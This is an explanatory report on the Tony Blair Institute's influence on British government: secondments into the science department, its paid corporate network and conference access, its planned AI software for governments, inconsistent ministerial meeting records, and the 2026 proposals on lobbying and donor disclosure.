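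The reply about procurement is consistent with much of what former staff described, because an adviser who introduces a minister to Oracle months before the government invites bids can affect the result without taking part in the procurement. But the claim that TBI refused to consider competitors directly contradicts TBI's statement that it is impartial. Emails or minutes from one of those discussions would help settle the matter, but nobody has published any.

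Named people have defended the partnership, though mostly before the allegations appeared. In 2020 Ablo told Lindquist that governments trusted TBI "because we don't come with an external agenda". The presidents of Ghana and Rwanda, Nana Akufo-Addo and Paul Kagame, praised the vaccination project in Oracle's press release. The system was free and just launching, so they could not yet know how well it would work or what it might cost later. The 2025 articles do not quote any official from the African governments that TBI advised.

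## Staff in government, paid membership and disclosure rules

In November 2024 TBI sent a senior policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, on secondment to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI and data policy. In a secondment, an employee works temporarily for another organisation, often while the first employer keeps paying the salary. TBI paid for Westgarth's posting, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*.

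Westgarth stayed for 11 months. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had advised the government on delivering its AI Opportunities Action Plan and given "strategic steer" on the plan's priorities. People often overstate their roles on LinkedIn, so this is modest evidence of influence. The dates are more telling, because Westgarth was in DSIT in May 2025, when Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the National Data Library. The department was therefore taking advice from TBI while one of TBI's employees worked there, though it is unclear whether he was involved with the library.

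Laura Gilbert had been the director of an AI team in Downing Street. When she later returned to government on secondment, the Ellison Institute of Technology probably employed her, and TBI hired her afterwards. openDemocracy opens its story by stating that TBI hired a senior civil servant and then seconded them straight back to their old job. But Gilbert told openDemocracy that she went back "via a secondment from the Ellison Institute", to hand over to an interim replacement while her team moved into DSIT. After four months she left again and became TBI's head of AI. Democracy for Sale also reports that she worked for the Ellison Institute for four months before joining TBI.

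If that is right, TBI did not second her, but an employee of Ellison's institute was working in DSIT. The task she describes was limited, and a team that loses its director may well need a handover. TBI said she had agreed to help oversee the transfer of her team. The Ellison Institute did not respond to openDemocracy.

openDemocracy called the arrangement a potential loophole in the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs that ministers and officials take when they leave government. One aim of these rules is to stop people from exploiting their old contacts. Someone who returns on secondment has no need to lobby former colleagues from outside, because they are colleagues again.

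Other companies also lent staff to Kyle. Faculty, an AI company with links to TBI, sent someone to his office one day a week for two months during the 2024 election campaign, a donation Labour valued at £36,000. It then seconded an employee to DSIT for four months. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. They came from the education and housing ministries, so they are weak evidence that the DSIT secondment helped Faculty win contracts. TBI had paid for Kyle to attend its technology policy programme in Brussels in 2023.

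Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, objected that the government was adding officials who "know how to do Big Tech's bidding". The government said it would "make no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry. It added that the usual propriety and ethics rules apply to everyone on secondment. TBI replied that Westgarth's posting was public knowledge because he had announced it at the time.

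The government has a reasonable case for borrowing AI specialists, who are expensive and whom a department may be unable to hire. But the public should not have to learn of a secondment from the employee's own announcement. In *The lobbying review* (2026), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked the government to publish details of all secondments into and out of departments, which would let outsiders check for conflicts of interest.

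In February 2026 the Guardian reported that the Treasury had asked TBI and technology companies for advice on AI, and campaigners objected. The government had approached TBI, as it had when the health department invited Refsum.

### TBI's plan to sell its own software

In March 2026 Democracy for Sale reported that TBI was also spending heavily on an "AI Incubator", launched in spring 2025, to build tools it hoped to sell to governments, particularly in the Gulf. Macon-Cooney and Gilbert run the incubator. Its unfinished products include a "delivery dashboard" to help political leaders make decisions and a "policy black box" that would process a government's policies and suggest a response. Both would use other companies' large language models.

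Supporters inside TBI argue that it understands government better than technology companies do. One former employee called the plan "insane" and asked what would stop OpenAI from doing the same. Another said the products existed only "on PowerPoint slides", and a third said the change of direction was the main reason for the layoffs in late 2025. TBI declined to comment, so the account relies on people who may have lost colleagues or jobs because of the project. A job advert for an AI engineer does confirm that the Incubator exists.

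According to the same sources, Ellison had planned to fund the Incubator but decided against it, so TBI funded it with money from other work. This counts against the idea that TBI only promotes what Ellison pays for.

Selling software would nonetheless make the conflict of interest more direct. At present, critics have to argue that TBI shapes its advice to please a donor, but if TBI sold a dashboard to a government it advised, TBI itself would profit. Ringfencing donations would not help, because the conflict would come from the sale. TBI's statement that it takes no part in procurement would also stop being true, since it would be a seller. A government could protect itself by barring TBI from advising on any purchase it might bid for, but that is difficult when TBI's staff work inside the ministry and help decide what the ministry needs.

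### The Global Network for Change

TBI also sells companies membership of its Global Network for Change, which its website describes as bringing together leaders from government, business and elsewhere. TBI had never published the network's members or fees. On 25 September 2026, two days before the Labour Party's annual conference, *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) described internal documents that set out both.

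Associate membership costs $25,000 a year, and higher tiers cost more. The documents offer members "networking" at events such as party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes". Members include AstraZeneca, Microsoft, Amazon, BP, Uber and Octopus Energy. A second story, *Tony’s minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026), listed six top-tier "strategic members": Coinbase, Visa, Bridgepoint, Redbird Capital, ServiceNow and General Catalyst.

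Oracle is not among these 12 companies, but TBI has not released a full list, so it could have joined without being named. Amazon and Microsoft compete with Oracle in cloud computing, and their membership makes it harder to describe TBI as a sales office for one company. The memberships also give TBI financial ties to several businesses that could gain from its advice on data and AI.

An anonymous source told Geoghegan that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join, and added, "We were charging whatever we could get away with charging". A £500,000 payment would be about 27 times the associate fee. A large payment is plausible because there are more expensive tiers, but no published document confirms the figure.

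Even at those prices, the network's fees could not replace Ellison's funding. Twelve companies paying the lowest fee would bring in $300,000 a year, less than 0.2 per cent of TBI's turnover in 2024. If all six strategic members paid £500,000, the total would be about $4 million, or 2.5 per cent of turnover. TBI did not say how much the network earns.

Paying members can get access to politicians. TBI planned 21 events at the Labour conference, more than the think tanks IPPR or Demos, with about 14 ministers speaking. Several members were to appear beside ministers responsible for their industries. Uber's policy director would discuss self-driving cars with the roads minister, and the president of ServiceNow, which has won defence contracts, would introduce a conversation with the defence secretary. In its programme, TBI said the companies "supported" these events but did not mention that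 they were members.

Bright (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference*, reported that Google DeepMind also sponsored two events and OpenAI sponsored a discussion with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. TBI and OpenAI also held a private reception, which the work and pensions secretary and a trade minister attended. The reception is harder to scrutinise than the panels, where an audience can hear what a company tells a minister.

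Sue Hawley, executive director of Spotlight on Corruption, said the network "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". A former TBI employee made the same complaint and recalled a colleague's warning not to describe it that way. TBI denied doing "anything improper or contrary to rules" and said it does not lobby for members. It compared the network to the sponsorship other organisations use to cover event costs, and said it has "a rigorous independence policy" with members and sponsors.

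The comparison with sponsorship is fair for much of the conference programme, but less convincing for the promised role in policy programmes, which goes beyond displaying a logo at an event. The documents are also sales material and may overstate the influence members get. TBI could clear up much of this by publishing the independence policy and explaining what "a more active role" means in practice.

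TBI stopped answering when Geoghegan asked about the £500,000 and about General Catalyst, whose logo was missing from an event where one of its executives spoke. It accused Democracy for Sale of "a partisan anti-TBI agenda" and said it would not engage further. Democracy for Sale does raise money from readers by publishing stories like these, but that doesn't affect whether the figure is correct.

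### What organisations and ministers must disclose

None of this obliges TBI to appear on Britain's lobbying register. The register, which Parliament created in 2014, covers only consultant lobbyists, who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. An organisation that argues for its own ideas, as TBI does when Blair meets a minister, does not have to register. Doug Chalmers chairs the Ethics and Integrity Commission, an advisory body that the government set up in 2025. He wrote in the commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that consultants do only 4 to 6 per cent of lobbying.

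Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review* lists two further exemptions, for businesses that are not registered for value added tax and for organisations that lobby only "incidentally" to their main work. If TBI did lobby for a member of its network, it might still argue that this was incidental to advising governments.

British law does not require think tanks to name their donors either. A company such as TBI has to file accounts, but these need not show who gave what. The public knows the size of Ellison's grants largely from his foundation's American tax filings. An individual who gave TBI the same sum directly from Britain could remain anonymous.

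The rules are stricter for ministers, whose departments must publish details of their official meetings with outside organisations and individuals, but not of party-political meetings. That exception matters for TBI because Blair, its chair, is a former Labour leader.

In November 2026, Corderoy and Geoghegan found three meetings that officials had recorded inconsistently (*Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions*). In June 2025 Blair met Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, and her department listed the purpose as "stakeholder engagement". When the reporters requested details, the department said the meeting had been party-political, and later deleted the entry. A month after the meeting, the department had quoted TBI in a press release about using AI to prevent prison violence. The timing gives the public reason to ask what the two discussed,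 but there are no official notes.

The other two meetings concerned foreign policy. The Foreign Office left a February 2026 meeting about Gaza between Blair and Yvette Cooper off the register, then added it and blamed an administrative error. Cooper's office said that she had met him in a personal capacity. The department had also published a meeting with David Lammy about the Middle East, which it later called political. None of the three meetings has a known connection to Oracle, but they show that the published records of ministers' meetings are an unreliable guide to Blair's access, since the same conversation can count as official or political depending on who is asked.

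The Liberal Democrat foreign affairs spokesperson, Calum Miller, called on the government to publish full details of the meetings. Tom Walker of Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, pointed out that Labour had objected in 2020 when a Conservative minister's department deleted records of her meetings with another think tank, the Institute of Economic Affairs. The department restored them within a fortnight.

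### The proposals of July 2026

In March 2026 the prime minister asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, after a scandal over Peter Mandelson, whom the government had sacked as ambassador to Washington. In its report on 9 July, the Commission proposed a single digital platform combining a register of all lobbyists with the government's records of meetings. It also said that government should refuse lobbying meetings with unregistered organisations, according to Allott (2026) in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*.

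The table sets the main proposals, as Spotlight on Corruption described them, beside the present rules.

| Subject | Present rules | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks that lobby for their own ideas | No need to register | Must register |
| Lobbyists' funding | No general duty to name donors | Must state how their organisation is funded |
| Informal meetings, such as at party conferences | Often missing from published records | Departments publish them |
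| Special advisers' meetings | Only those with media executives | All meetings with outside organisations |
| Maximum fine for lobbyists | £7,500 | £75,000 suggested, after consultation |

The proposals would bring TBI onto the register and could expose conversations at a private reception like the one with OpenAI, but they would do less about Blair's party-political meetings. Their effect would also depend heavily on the wording of the funding rule, because a loose one could let TBI describe its income as "philanthropic donations and corporate membership" without naming anyone.

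The Commission recommended exploring penalties for breaches of the rules on jobs after government, including penalties for the new employer. It warned that a legally enforceable system could deter talented people from joining the public sector. That concern applies to people like Gilbert, whose technical skills are in demand elsewhere, though clear rules might deter fewer of them than the Commission fears.

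The government had not responded by 24 November 2026, according to the Labour MP Phil Brickell. He wrote this the day before a Commons debate on lobbying, in an article that Geoghegan (2026) published as *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* In October, Chalmers had urged Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, to speed up reform and complained that "momentum has slowed".

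### Whether think tanks should have to name donors

Some think tanks already disclose more than TBI does. The Centre for European Reform's *Corporate members* groups the companies that fund this London think tank by how much they pay. Amazon, Microsoft and BP, all members of TBI's network, appear in a band marked "30-50K". Two donors chose to remain anonymous. But readers of the centre's papers on technology can find out that Amazon helps to fund the centre, whereas the members of TBI's network became public through a leak.

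The case for making such lists compulsory is that they help readers and officials judge advice. A minister can assess the argument for a central NHS data store on its merits, but few ministers have the time or expertise to check every technical claim. If they know that the author's largest donor founded a database company, they can see which claims need a second opinion. Voluntary disclosure works badly because the organisations with the most awkward donors have the strongest reason not to name them.

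Compulsory donor lists also have drawbacks. Some donors have good reasons to want privacy, such as fear of harassment over an unpopular cause, and might stop giving. Small charities would have more paperwork, though the Commission proposed lower registration fees for them. A list of names can also encourage people to treat a donation as proof of influence, as some opponents of digital ID did with Ellison's. Disclosure also does not give other groups more access to government. Spotlight on Corruption found that under the previous government 92 per cent of the business department's meetings were with corporations and 2 per cent with civil society, a balance that publishing the meetings sooner would not have changed.

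Lobbying can also improve laws, as a self-described "pro-lobbying" peer argued in July 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill* (2026). This supports allowing organisations to lobby, but it hardly justifies letting them conceal who pays for it.

Parliament could meet some of the objections by requiring organisations that lobby ministers to name only donors who give more than, say, £100,000 a year. This threshold would spare most small charities and their supporters but still cover Ellison's foundation. It would miss a company that paid TBI's lowest membership fee, about £18,500, and then appeared on a panel with the minister who regulates it.
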